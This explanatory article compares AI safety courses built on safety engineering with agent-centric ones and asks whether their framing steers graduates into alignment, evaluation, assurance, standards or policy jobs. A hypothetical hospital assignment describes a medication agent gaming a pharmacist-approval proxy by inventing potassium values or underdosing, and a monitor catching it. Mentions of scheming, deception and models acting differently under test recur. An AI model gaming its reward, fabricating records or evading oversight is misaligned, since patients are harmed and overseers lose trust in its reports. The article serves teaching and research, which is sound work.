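# The framing of AI safety courses and the careers of their students

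## Two ways of teaching AI safety, and the jobs in the field

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. People learn it in graduate seminars, doctoral centres, free online courses and short modules for working engineers. The teaching draws on two separate traditions. Safety engineering began in the 1950s with missiles and early-warning systems, and later spread to railways, power stations and hospitals. Research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, is much younger and developed largely outside universities.

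A course's framing is the problem it presents as central, which shapes its methods and examples. A safety-engineering course treats AI safety as managing hazards in a whole system of technology, people and organisations. An agent-centric course treats it as making a capable AI agent (a system that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision) pursue the goals its designers intend. People often suppose that the framing also influences which jobs students take, with safety-engineering students going into assurance, evaluation, standards and policy, and agent-centric students going into alignment research at AI companies. This can be true only if the courses really differ and the jobs are distinct enough to tell apart.

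### One hospital agent

A hospital might let an AI agent order medication. The agent reads the patient's record, looks up the latest laboratory results and enters an order. A pharmacist checks the order, and a nurse gives the drug.

This is only slightly ahead of current practice. Utah has let an agent from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing its output for the first 250 patients, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). HLTH (2026) reported that the hospital group Advocate Health uses an agent to summarise records for the pharmacists who verify orders. *MedAgentBench* (2025) offers a ready-made test bed, a virtual hospital record system where one kind of task for language models starts with checking a patient's most recent potassium level. The system holds 100 de-identified patient profiles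 and 300 tasks written by two internal-medicine physicians, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks. Potassium is a good running example because both too little and too much can stop the heart.

### The safety-engineering assignment

Students on a safety-engineering course would probably start with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a form of hazard analysis. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm and for the constraints that would prevent it. The standard guide is Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA is based on STAMP, a model of accidents that treats safety as a problem of control. In this model, accidents happen when nothing enforces the right limits on how a system behaves, and they can happen even when every part is working. The handbook gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental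 company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices worked as designed, but the motion of the ferries triggered them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

STPA has four steps. The students begin with losses, meaning anything of value that the people with a stake in the system refuse to lose. Here those might be injury or death of a patient (L-1) and damage to the hospital's reputation (L-2). From the losses they work back to hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Three would do for a first pass:

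- H-1: a patient receives a dose outside the safe range [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: a patient receives a drug meant for someone else [L-1, L-2]
- H-3: a patient goes without a needed drug [L-1, L-2]

A published analysis of a radiotherapy system, *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, has a similar list that includes the wrong patient, the wrong dose and delayed treatment. The handbook's rules exclude "the model invents a lab result", though beginners will want to add it. It is a cause inside one component, and focusing on causes this early narrows the search. Each hazard can be reversed to give a constraint. For example, the wrong dose becomes "patients must receive doses within the safe range".

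The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command whom and what each party learns in return. The physician sets the treatment, the agent enters orders, the pharmacist approves or rejects them, and the nurse administers the treatment. At the level above, managers choose which wards use the agent, and the vendor ships updates. Every controller, human or software, works from a picture of the thing it controls, and that picture can be out of date. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to expose a fault, such as a pharmacist who must approve orders without seeing the lab result behind them. The *STPA Handbook* also warns against assuming that the arrows show obedience, since a controller may send a command that nobody follows. The method can therefore represent an agent that ignores its instructions, which people from the alignment side may not expect.

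In the third step the students take each control action and ask how it could become unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to software with machine learning in it, lists the possibilities: the action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or cut short. For the agent's order of potassium, part of the table might read:

| How the action goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
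|---|---|---|
| Absent | The agent places no order although the patient's potassium is dangerously low | H-3 |
| Incorrect | The agent orders potassium for a patient whose level is already high | H-1 |
| Mistimed | The agent orders a dose after a nurse has given one and before the new result arrives | H-1 |
| Prolonged | The agent keeps a daily order running after the level has recovered | H-1 |

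The pharmacist's approvals need their own table, and so do the decisions people made long before the agent was deployed on the ward. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a study of STPA on AI systems, found unsafe actions such as a data team picking the wrong clinical variables for a model, or developers having no time to deal with safety requirements before a deadline.

The fourth step is to work out why any of this would happen. The lab result might be three days old and the interface doesn't mark it as stale, or the pharmacist might have approved two hundred good orders in a row and stopped reading them. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, an STPA study of diagnostic AI, lists automation bias and misleading explanations among such causes. Each scenario leads to a requirement, for example that the system block any potassium order based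 on a result older than a set number of hours.

Finally, the students write a short safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim needs to be specific, such as "The agent is safe enough to propose potassium orders for adults on two wards, with a pharmacist approving each one", because "The agent is safe" is too broad to support. The students argue for the claim one hazard at a time, using test results, incident logs and records of how often pharmacists reject orders. A classmate then tries to refute the argument.

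### The agent-centric assignment

An agent-centric instructor could use the same hospital example to teach a different problem, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by means its designers did not intend. Suppose the developer trained the agent to maximise the share of its orders that pharmacists approve. The approval rate is a proxy for good prescribing, but an agent can raise it without prescribing well. Students would have to find out whether this agent does so, and whether a supervisor would notice.

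The students would run the experiment in MedAgentBench's record system. In half of the runs, they delete the potassium result that the agent needs, so that the right move (order a blood test and wait) earns no approval. In the other half, they leave it in. They count how often the agent enters a made-up value, or orders less than the patient needs because small doses pass review. Then they repeat the runs with a copy of the model that never had the approval training. This comparison is the hard part of the design, because a wrong dose looks the same in the record whether the agent was gaming the score or was bad at arithmetic. The students also cannot rely on the agent's account of what it did. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a newer test of medical agents, checks each action against the state of the record afterwards, and the students would want to do the same.

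For the second half of the experiment, the students need a supervisor, either a person or another model, who reads the agent's log and flags suspicious orders. They can vary how much of the log the supervisor sees. Even a good supervisor's flags can be mostly false alarms. If the agent enters 1,000 orders and games 10 of them, the supervisor might catch nine of those ten but also wrongly flag 5% of the honest orders. That adds about 50 false alarms, so only nine of about 59 flags, roughly 15%, are real. The students hand in a short research paper with a plot of these rates.

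The two assignments miss different problems. The agent-centric class studies the model and treats the hospital as fixed, so it may never hear about the stale lab result. Software can cause errors on a ward even when it has no objective to game. In *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?*, Redwood, Rajakumar and colleagues (2011) searched five months of medication incidents at a large English hospital for errors of this kind. The safety-engineering class covers the ward but tends to take test results at face value. If the model behaves better under test than in use, the evidence in the safety case is much weaker than it seems. Each analysis also affects the other, since a pharmacist who gets fifty false alarms a day has a very good reason to stop reading them.

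The methods taught in the two classes do not require this division. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to people losing control of an AI system, the central worry in many alignment courses. It lists human extinction and authoritarian control among the possible losses, and it singles out badly timed control actions because an AI system may act much faster than the humans meant to control it.

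### What real courses teach

The University of York comes closest to the pure safety-engineering type. Its *Short courses in systems safety engineering* for 2026–27 consist of eight modules, each with three days on campus and an optional assessment of about 65 hours. The *Hazard and Risk Assessment* module covers STAMP, STPA and older techniques such as HAZOP, in which a team checks a design for deviations from what its designers intended. It also covers the ALARP principle, under which operators must reduce a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. In *Safety Case Development and Review*, students write safety arguments in text and diagrams and learn to criticise other people's.

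Only one of the eight modules, *AI and Autonomous Systems Safety*, has AI in its title. It starts from existing engineering practice and covers what has to change for AI. One learning outcome is being able to make a compelling safety case for an autonomous system. The six-item reading list includes a book on AI in medicine and guidance on assuring machine-learning components. Judging by their titles, none of the items is mainly about a model that games its objective.

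York also hosts a doctoral centre, SAINTS, where students spend four years full-time on a *PhD in Safe AI*. The centre focuses on lifelong safety assurance, which means keeping justified confidence in an AI system as the system and its surroundings change. It admits philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and economists as well as computer scientists, and York offers them courses on the legal, ethical and societal sides of their research.

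BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free courses online, sits at the other end. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks, in groups of about eight with an expert leading the discussion. Its topics are:

- alignment, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers)
- mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes from its internals
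- evaluations and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults
- AI control, a set of safeguards meant to hold even if the model is working against its operators
- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems that outperform them

Hazard analysis and safety cases are not on the list.

The winter 2024 version of the University of Toronto's graduate course on alignment was more theoretical. Roughly the first half covered idealised models of powerful AI, such as optimal planners, because one can make precise statements about how they would behave. The second half covered language models and much the same techniques as BlueDot does. The instructor believed it was only the fifth time a major university had taught alignment as a regular course, and told students that the course's organisation would be very experimental.

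Harvard's *CS 2881R*, from autumn 2025, combines the two ways of teaching. It planned a student experiment for nearly every weekly meeting. In the week on scheming, reward hacking and deception, the experiment was to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie, which is very close to the agent-centric hospital assignment. In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, the instructor, Boaz Barak, also asked applicants to replicate a variant of "emergent misalignment", the finding that training a model on narrowly bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. But the same post lists lessons from aviation and transportation safety among the possible topics, and the schedule includes content policy, defence in depth, and standards and audits, though it puts standards and audits in a week on emotional reliance.

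Stanford's CS120 is even harder to place. Its autumn 2024 schedule starts with the meaning of safe AI, moves to reward functions and human preferences in the second week, and ends with scalable oversight. Guest lectures in between cover decision-making in safety-critical applications, the validation of AI systems and technical governance. For the final project, students could run an experiment, review a literature or write policy recommendations, so two people taking the same course could practise quite different jobs.

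An eight-week introduction to machine-learning safety mixes the two types of teaching most thoroughly, and classifying it as either would be arbitrary. The course stresses long-term, high-consequence risks and teaches safety engineering in its second week, before any lecture on robustness or honesty. That week, students watch a lecture on risk decomposition and accident models and complete a written assignment on risk models. The optional readings include an introduction to STAMP and a critique of safety tools that assume linear chains of causes. Students have two choices for the required reading, one of which includes an essay arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI probably ends in an AI takeover.

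The one published survey of such courses, *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), reviewed public course pages from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, BlueDot and others. It found that the university courses follow a common sequence. Students first learn how the models work, then study safety concepts such as robustness, interpretability and alignment, and then practise evaluation by designing tests, analysing failures and proposing mitigations. Courses in Japan leaned towards ethics and literacy, with less technical practice.

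The survey is a weak basis for claims about the whole field. Tan and colleagues call their scan illustrative rather than exhaustive. They write that all the courses outside Japan include at least partial technical practice, but rate Princeton's and MIT's as "limited" in their table. More importantly, the survey omits York's course and every other course built on safety engineering, so its finding of a common core is about courses that start from the model.

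Their own seven-week course at a Japanese university, which enrolled 35 students, again mixes the two approaches. The lectures cover agent foundations and corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off). The final project consists mostly of steps that would be familiar to a safety engineer. Teams identify the people a system affects and the harms it could do them, choose evaluation methods, set criteria for success and justify their mitigations.

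### Five kinds of job

The jobs fall into five families, which the table sorts by what people do all day and what they produce.

| Job family | Daily work | Typical employers | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research: making AI systems pursue intended goals, and detecting when they do not | Training models, running experiments on their behaviour, studying their internals | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research, university groups | Research papers and training methods |
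| Evaluation: testing AI models for dangerous capabilities or unwanted behaviour | Building test tasks, running models through them, trying to provoke failures | The UK's AI Security Institute, independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research, AI companies | Test suites and reports on particular models |
| Assurance: giving others justified confidence in a system's safety | Analysing hazards, reviewing evidence, auditing, interviewing engineers | Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices, Lloyd's Register, hospitals, consultancies | Safety cases, audit reports, certificates |
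| Standards: agreeing what developers and operators should do | Drafting requirements, negotiating wording in committees, answering comments | The British Standards Institution, the US standards institute NIST, large companies | Published standards and guidance |
| Policy: deciding and advising on rules for AI | Analysing proposals, briefing officials, drafting rules | The European Commission, regulators, think tanks such as RAND, policy teams at AI companies | Laws, regulations and briefings |

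An employer's name doesn't show which family a job belongs to. An AI company hires alignment researchers, evaluators and policy staff. The UK institute runs tests, but BlueDot lists it under technical policy when it tells students where the course can lead. Tan and colleagues describe Japan's AI Safety Institute as covering both evaluation methods and standards. An inspector who looks for flaws in safety cases at a medicines regulator is doing assurance in a policy body. A record of where graduates go therefore has to include their roles as well as their employers, and a list of logos on a course's web page gives only the employers.

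Evaluation work belongs to both traditions. In safety engineering, it follows from the hazard analysis. The *STPA Handbook* says analysts can derive test cases and test plans from causal scenarios, and the University of York teaches another module, on system safety assessment, whose outputs serve as evidence in the safety case. In the agent-centric tradition, evaluation starts from a hypothesis about the model and is often the research result itself. Barak told prospective students at Harvard that measurement and evaluation would be a significant part of the course.

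In the hospital, both approaches can lead to the same test. One evaluator deletes the potassium result because the hazard analysis identified missing data as a cause of overdoses, while another does so to see whether the agent will make up a number. They run the same model on the same records, so an employer who needs that test built could hire from either class.

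## The view that a course's framing steers its students' careers

Either of the two hospital classes could produce someone able to build the potassium test, but their graduates might never apply for the same jobs. People who think framing steers careers can point to five things a course may change: which problems its students care about, what work they can show an employer, whom they know, which credentials they hold, and which jobs they have heard of. None of these effects has to be strong, because they can add up. For example, a student might finish with a safety case, a few acquaintances at an air traffic control company and credit towards an engineering title, each of which is a small reason to take the same kind of job.

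These influences should matter most to people who arrive undecided, and BlueDot expects some of its applicants to be undecided. It describes one group of likely applicants as people at top universities, or recently out of them, who know AI safety matters but don't yet know what the jobs are.

### Problems and portfolios

A student who spends six weeks reading about models that deceive their supervisors will probably come to see this as an important problem, and the obvious places to work on it are those with access to the most capable models. A student who spends the same weeks reading about out-of-date lab results and tired pharmacists will think of hospitals, device makers and regulators. In both cases, the choice of problem narrows the list of employers before the student looks at any vacancies.

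BlueDot Impact deliberately uses its courses' framing to steer students' careers. It promises that participants in *AGI Strategy*, its introductory course on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work), will leave with a view on which problems matter most and which path fits their skills. BlueDot's *About this blog* advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs. If newcomers follow that advice, whoever taught them what the problems are has a good deal of influence over where they apply.

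Ibrahim Habli, who directs the University of York's doctoral centre SAINTS, argues in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts* that methods for dealing with safety already exist and nobody needs to reinvent them. Ana MacIntosh, who runs its operations, calls AI and robots advanced tools in the university's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, and isn't concerned that they will "run away by themselves". A student who comes to agree with her has little reason to join a team that studies whether models scheme against their developers.

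Still, York's students can easily find the other set of problems. The University of York's *SAINTS CDT* lists *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, as optional reading for applicants. One of the centre's two research themes covers human oversight of increasingly autonomous systems, a topic an alignment researcher would recognise. The two framings differ in emphasis, and that difference probably steers students only gently.

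The work a student can show afterwards is more concrete. In the University of York's *MSc Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, the individual project carries six times the credit of an ordinary module. Recent projects include a process for assessing how technical changes affect the safety of civil ships, and a study of how to manage gaps in the safety cases of legacy systems. A shipping or defence company could judge these projects quickly, but an alignment team could think one was good and still not know whether its author can train a model.

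BlueDot's students leave with a different kind of work sample. After the technical course they can apply for a Project Sprint, where they work with an expert on a contribution to the field, and BlueDot reports that many alumni build their first portfolio piece this way. Such a piece has the opposite weakness, because a nuclear operator can't judge from a plot of a supervisor's false alarms whether the applicant can write a safety argument.

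This may be the easiest of the five influences to undo. A York student who wants to move can run a small experiment on a freely available model over a few weekends. It is harder to know which experiment an alignment team would find interesting, and knowing someone on the team helps with that.

### Contacts, credentials and next steps

The people students meet differ even more than the coursework does. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Lifelong Safety Assurance* lists 35 partner organisations for SAINTS, including the air traffic control company NATS, Jaguar Land Rover, BAE Systems, two health service trusts, the medicines regulator and the British Standards Institution. Several are software or AI firms, but none develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

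SAINTS students work for some of these organisations during the PhD, on "research exchanges" with a partner in industry or the public sector. The University of York's *Join SAINTS as a partner* also invites partners to give guest lectures, present case studies and help shape the centre's research goals. Sarah Dow, a research manager at NATS, told the University of York that students should stay in regular touch with partners, partly because this can open up career pathways. MacIntosh describes supporting the partners' recruitment as part of her job.

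The University of York says on its course page that "some" partners expect to offer jobs to graduates, but elsewhere it tells applicants that "many" do. Both statements describe expectations, since the first students began the four-year PhD in September 2024 and the full-time ones have about two years left.

The schedule for Harvard's AI safety course, CS 2881R, listed ten guest lecturers. Eight worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The other two were Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, both scheduled for the week on deception. None came from a hospital, a regulator or a manufacturer. Barak, the instructor, also works at OpenAI. He discloses this as a potential conflict of interest and writes that he would consider it a great success if graduates worked in AI safety in any capacity, including in government or for OpenAI's competitors.

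A guest who talks for part of an afternoon has much less contact with students than a partner who hosts one, and probably has less effect on their careers. BlueDot Impact goes further than guest lectures by scouting for promising participants during the course and introducing them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships. It also claims that hiring managers at all the major AI companies recruit from its community, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

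Credentials steer careers more narrowly, because they help only where an employer or client values them. BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, accredits the University of York's MSc on behalf of the Engineering Council as partly meeting the academic requirement for the professional title of Chartered Engineer, so the degree alone doesn't make anyone chartered. Those who pass the assessment of a safety short course at York can count it towards the MSc, if they are eligible. BlueDot gives its graduates a digital certificate to share on LinkedIn or with employers.

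The title of York's MSc is probably of some value to a railway or nuclear operator and very little to an alignment team. But most of the students already work in fields such as aerospace, energy and defence, and applicants with a degree need at least two years of relevant industrial experience. For them the credential is more a reason to stay in safety work than a way into it. This kind of steering is easy to miss because the student's job may hardly change.

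Finally, each course includes suggestions for what students might do next. The table compares York's two degrees with BlueDot's technical course and the course in BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*.

| Course | Next steps it names |
|---|---|
| York, MSc in Safety Critical Systems Engineering | Safety engineer or adviser, independent safety assessor, safety manager, software safety consultant |
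| York, PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS) | Safety roles for AI and autonomous systems in industry, regulation and the public sector; postdoctoral fellowships |
| BlueDot, Technical AI Safety | Safety teams at AI companies; research fellowships such as MATS and Anthropic Fellows; technical policy at government institutes or AI companies; starting a project or organisation |
| BlueDot, Frontier AI Governance | Research, a policy role, further study, a project of one's own |

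BlueDot's lists leave out independent safety assessors, and York's MSc list leaves out research fellowships. The lists overlap in the public sector, where SAINTS and BlueDot's technical course both hope to place people. Both organisations also offer help with the steps they list. SAINTS has a careers lead on its academic staff who helps students write a professional development plan, and BlueDot offers to help participants choose and get into a fellowship.

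### Career funneling

The best evidence that institutions can influence careers in this way comes from a study of elite undergraduates. In *Career Funneling* (2016), Binder, Davis and Bloom asked why so many graduates of top American universities go into the same few jobs. In 2014, nearly half of the Harvard graduates entering work went into finance, consulting or technology. Binder and her colleagues thought that explanations based on high pay and family background left out how students learn on campus which jobs to want.

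The researchers interviewed 56 people in 2013 and 2014, 29 from Stanford and 27 from Harvard. Thirty-nine were students and 17 had graduated within the previous three years. The researchers began with members of business, finance, consulting and law clubs, then widened the search to people interested in technology, medicine, education and research. In interviews of one to two hours, they asked how people had first heard of various professions, how their plans had changed, and which jobs they saw as high or low in status.

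Only two of the 56 students knew the basics of finance before college, both of them children of Wall Street parents, and none knew anything about consulting. One Stanford graduate recalled that the consultancy Bain held a recruiting session on the first day of classes and that applications to the three biggest consultancies were due about two weeks later. Firms paid the universities for access to students, in some cases tens of thousands of dollars a year.

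Students who watched their friends apply began to treat these jobs as proof that they had lived up to their university, and to look down on the alternatives. A Stanford graduate who cared deeply about equality in education dropped the idea of training as a teacher because she felt she couldn't "just" be a teacher with a Stanford degree.

In a survey of Harvard's 2014 graduates that Binder and colleagues cite, about 31% were heading into finance or consulting, but only about 6% wanted to be in those fields in ten years. This makes it hard to attribute such career choices entirely to settled preferences.

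In AI safety, BlueDot's introductions to hiring managers and York's research exchanges resemble recruitment, and BlueDot's undecided early-career applicants resemble the students who had never heard of consulting. So the study supports the idea that contacts and advertised next steps can influence people, at least when they start out uncertain.

This research gives much less support to the idea that course content steers students' careers. Binder and colleagues found that no other structure on campus, including course work, directed students towards these jobs as powerfully as on-campus recruitment did. One Stanford student was shocked to find classmates from her English course going into finance. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Binder wrote that professors mostly don't urge students to make such choices. A woman who had studied at both universities thought they differed less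 in the classroom than in how many people were recruiting for technical jobs.

The study can't show how large any of these effects are, because it relies on people's memories of how they decided and has no comparison group of similar students at universities without the recruiters. The authors also accept that their focus on elites limits what they can say about other institutions. An engineer on York's MSc with years in industry surely knows more about the job market than a Harvard freshman did. Someone who applies for a course called Technical AI Safety has also partly chosen a field already, whereas the undergraduates came to university for a general education.

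### The course and its host

If contacts matter more than course work, the institution may be shaping students' careers in ways that people attribute to the course's framing. York had its network before SAINTS had any students. Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university set up a programme on assuring autonomous systems in 2018, and NATS describes about five years of joint projects with York. If York replaced hazard analysis with reward hacking, its students would still know people at NATS. Similarly, a hazard-analysis course at Harvard with the same instructor might still get visitors from OpenAI.

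Another British doctoral centre, the Safe and Trusted AI CDT, strengthens this objection. It concentrates on symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit rules and logic, according to its *Training the next generation of experts*. That framing differs from York's, but UKRI, the UK's public research funder, supports both centres, and both work closely with industry. Students at the Safe and Trusted AI CDT do a group project with industrial partners and can take internships at partner organisations, according to its *PhD programme*. SAINTS's placements may therefore result more from how Britain funds doctoral centres than from safety engineering.

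The comparison between Harvard and Stanford also suggests that recruiting can affect students' careers even when courses teach the same view of computing. Technology firms recruited more intensively at Stanford, where the computer science department ran much of the process. Binder and colleagues link this to the smaller number of Harvard graduates who took first jobs in technology.

The best reply is that an institution's contacts depend partly on what it teaches. Dow says NATS supports SAINTS for its emphasis on safety assurance, which NATS needs to get its own systems approved. York's partners helped develop the centre so that graduates would have the skills they look for. A course about whole systems also has an educational reason to send students into industry. According to the summary of York's proposal published by UKRI (2023), students will gain experience with users, companies and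 safety regulators so that they can understand the settings in which people use the technology. Students on an agent-centric course, by contrast, can do much of their work with a laptop and access to a model.

Harvard's schedule shows that a course's content influences whom its students meet, since the guests changed with the topic while the host stayed the same. The week on interpretability had four guests from AI companies scheduled to speak on it, the week on content policies had someone from OpenAI's product policy team, and the week on deception had guests from Redwood and Apollo. But the guest for the week on economics was OpenAI's chief economist, although plenty of economists work elsewhere, so the instructor's own network probably played a part too.

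According to this reply, a framing can still affect careers, but only over several years, as it attracts the partners, guests and accreditors that suit it. An instructor who rewrites a syllabus shouldn't expect graduates' jobs to change the following summer. The distinction between framing and host hardly matters to a student choosing between York and BlueDot, who gets both with either course. It is much more important for a university that wants to send more people into assurance, since finding a hospital willing to take students might do more than adding a module on STPA.

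### Graduates outside the expected track

BlueDot Impact's reports about its graduates don't fit the simple version of the view, that agent-centric courses lead students to alignment teams at AI companies. In a post for people finishing an introductory course, BlueDot said its graduates had gone to those teams, but also to the model-testing organisation METR, the British and American government AI safety institutes, the European Commission and think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Only three of the 25 employers on its technical course page develop frontier models, and the others include NATO, the United Nations and *Time*.

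A defender of this view can answer that these reports pool people from different courses. The governance course page lists the same 25 names. BlueDot Impact started with alignment courses in 2022 and had added governance and biosecurity by late 2024. The list could look the same even if every alignment graduate had joined a company's safety team and every governance graduate had joined a think tank. But at least one alignment graduate became an AI policy manager, at the Responsible AI Institute, according to a testimonial in BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Operations Bootcamp*.

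The better reply drops the division into two tracks. An agent-centric course makes students interested in what capable models do, and organisations outside the AI companies, such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, need people with that interest. BlueDot told its alignment students that people on that track often go on to model-testing organisations and technical policy roles as well as company safety teams.

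On this version of the view, framing affects what graduates work on more than the type of employer they join. Graduates of agent-centric courses should end up working on frontier models, whether for a company, a charity or a government, and graduates of safety-engineering courses on hazardous systems in use, whether they write the safety case or inspect it for a regulator. A BlueDot graduate at METR is therefore evidence for the view, while one in an aircraft maker's safety department would be evidence against it.

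The looser version is more believable, but it no longer matches each framing to its own family of jobs, because graduates of both kinds of course can go into evaluation or policy. It is also harder to test with the lists that courses publish. The 25 employers BlueDot lists include no hospital, railway or aircraft maker, as this version would predict. But BlueDot chose those names to attract people who want to work on frontier AI, so it would have had little reason to advertise a graduate at a railway company.

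## The view that students and employers do the sorting

A railway engineer who takes York's MSc and then returns to the railway would probably have stayed there without the degree, even though her career fits the idea that framing steers careers. People who hold the rival view think most differences between graduates are selection effects like this one, meaning differences that existed before the students enrolled. Students pick courses that suit the careers they already want, admissions staff choose among them, and employers settle the rest through pay, location and hiring rules. On this view, the courses may teach a great deal but have little effect on where graduates work.

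### Getting onto a course

The "vast majority" of people on York's MSc already work in industry, and for 2025 entry the University of York listed career opportunities mostly in the fields they came from, with jobs such as naval engineer and automotive engineer. A survey of graduates would find many people working in aerospace and defence, but nearly as many probably already worked there when they started the course.

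The entry rules also limit who can take the course. York requires at least two years in industry, or five for applicants without a degree. People on student visas can't take the part-time version, the one that fits around a job.

SAINTS, York's doctoral centre, recruits almost the opposite group. It requires no industrial experience, and the university doesn't admit anyone who wants to do the PhD part-time while keeping a full-time job. The stipend is £20,780 a year, tax-free, which would be a large pay cut for most mid-career engineers. Both programmes teach safety as a property of whole systems, so if their graduates end up in different jobs, as seems likely, that shared framing can't be the reason.

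SAINTS does, to some extent, select applicants who fit its own framing. Applicants submit an expression of interest explaining how they fit one of its two research themes. Academic staff assess the forms without names, then invite the best candidates to a day of group discussions and an interview. About twelve people start each September, and a limited number of the funded places can go to international students.

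The test of fit is fairly loose, though. Applicants don't need a supervisor or a research proposal, and York decides on projects after making offers. Since one theme covers human oversight, someone who mainly wanted to study how models deceive the people overseeing them could write a reasonable application.

### How MATS selects

MATS, a research fellowship that BlueDot suggests as a next step after its technical course, is far more selective and accepts about 4–7% of applicants. Fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research.

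In the round for winter 2027, applicants could enter one or more of seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, policy and governance, and biosecurity. According to MATS, the first stage included a 20-minute reasoning test and two longer written answers. Applicants on the empirical track then took one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, with three to five hours of coding for those who reached the coding test. Mentors then review the applications, often using their own interviews and work tests, and rank the people they want. A matching process combines their rankings with the applicants'.

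MATS also wants applicants who are committed to alignment, security and governance, "not just a general career in AI", and expects them to know the main arguments about AI risk already. *Applying to MATS* (MATS, 2026) describes an ideal applicant who knows as much as a graduate of one of BlueDot's courses, has research or policy experience and strongly wants a career in AI safety research. Some past fellows got in without expecting to, so the description isn't a strict minimum. Still, if most fellows arrive wanting an alignment career, it would be odd to credit the fellowship when they go on to have one.

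Laura Thomas-Walters, a specialist in programme evaluation, makes this argument in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026). She notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. She writes that MATS may be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect". Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme deliberately picks the strongest applicants because its main aim is to get them into AI safety careers faster. He also said that mentors decide who gets in and that MATS staff only help.

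*MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of analyses of the summer 2026 round, gives more detailed figures, but it isn't clear who wrote it. Its totals of about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers give an offer rate of 5.5%, which fits the range MATS publishes. It also includes scoring weights, which don't appear on MATS's admissions pages. Its overview, dated 10 May, describes the summer programme as just started, although MATS had announced a June start. Until MATS confirms the weights, they are best treated as an illustration of how such a filter could work.

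The formula for the empirical track is:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering makes up half of the technical execution score, and software engineering and mathematics make up the rest. Before the research score goes into the formula, it is multiplied by a number that depends on how close the applicant's experience is to the projects they applied for: 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

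Suppose two applicants each score 80 out of 100 for research and 70 each for technical execution and soft skills. One has studied deceptive models, and the other has done hazard analysis for ships, which a reviewer might well class as distant. The first gets an overall score of 75 and the second gets 59. Even perfect marks for technical execution and soft skills would raise the second applicant's score only to 74. A filter like this would keep safety engineers out of alignment research whatever their course had made them want to do. According to *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, the weights came from judgment, not from data on who does well.

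About 445 people applied through the policy and strategy track and 250 through technical governance, according to *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* Both tracks used analytical communication as a criterion in place of technical execution. So before the fellowship began, applicants had sorted themselves by type of work and reviewers had judged them by different standards.

The most interesting result, if it is genuine, is that applicants' beliefs about AI risks predicted whether mentors ranked them. Applicants put a list of AI risks in order and were scored on how closely their answer matched a reference order. *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth on this score, against 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants listed, including courses, was almost useless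 as a predictor. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant, choosing the one who had listed more kinds would identify the ranked applicant about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Pay

MATS mentors work for many of the organisations that fellows hope to join, so their rankings are already close to hiring decisions. Employers also sort people more bluntly through the pay they offer.

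In October 2026 the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that Anthropic was advertising an alignment post at $350,000 to $500,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) listed the same range in March, and an earlier version had offered $315,000 to $340,000. Anthropic also advertised a London version of the job (2026).

For evaluation, two government bodies offer a comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert for a team that studies whether models behave differently when they are being tested. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute (NIST), described its opening in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. For assurance, the self-driving car company Waymo hires traditional safety engineers, as in *System Safety Engineer* (2026) and *Senior System Safety Engineer, Operations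 & Fleet Response* (2026). BSI, the British Standards Institution, wanted someone to lead its work on AI certification and regulation, and the UK's National Physical Laboratory, which sets measurement standards, wanted a principal scientist in trustworthy AI.

| Job family | Employer and place | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Anthropic, San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Alignment research | Anthropic, London | £250,000–£270,000 |
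| Alignment research and risk mitigation | OpenAI | $380,000–$500,000, plus equity |
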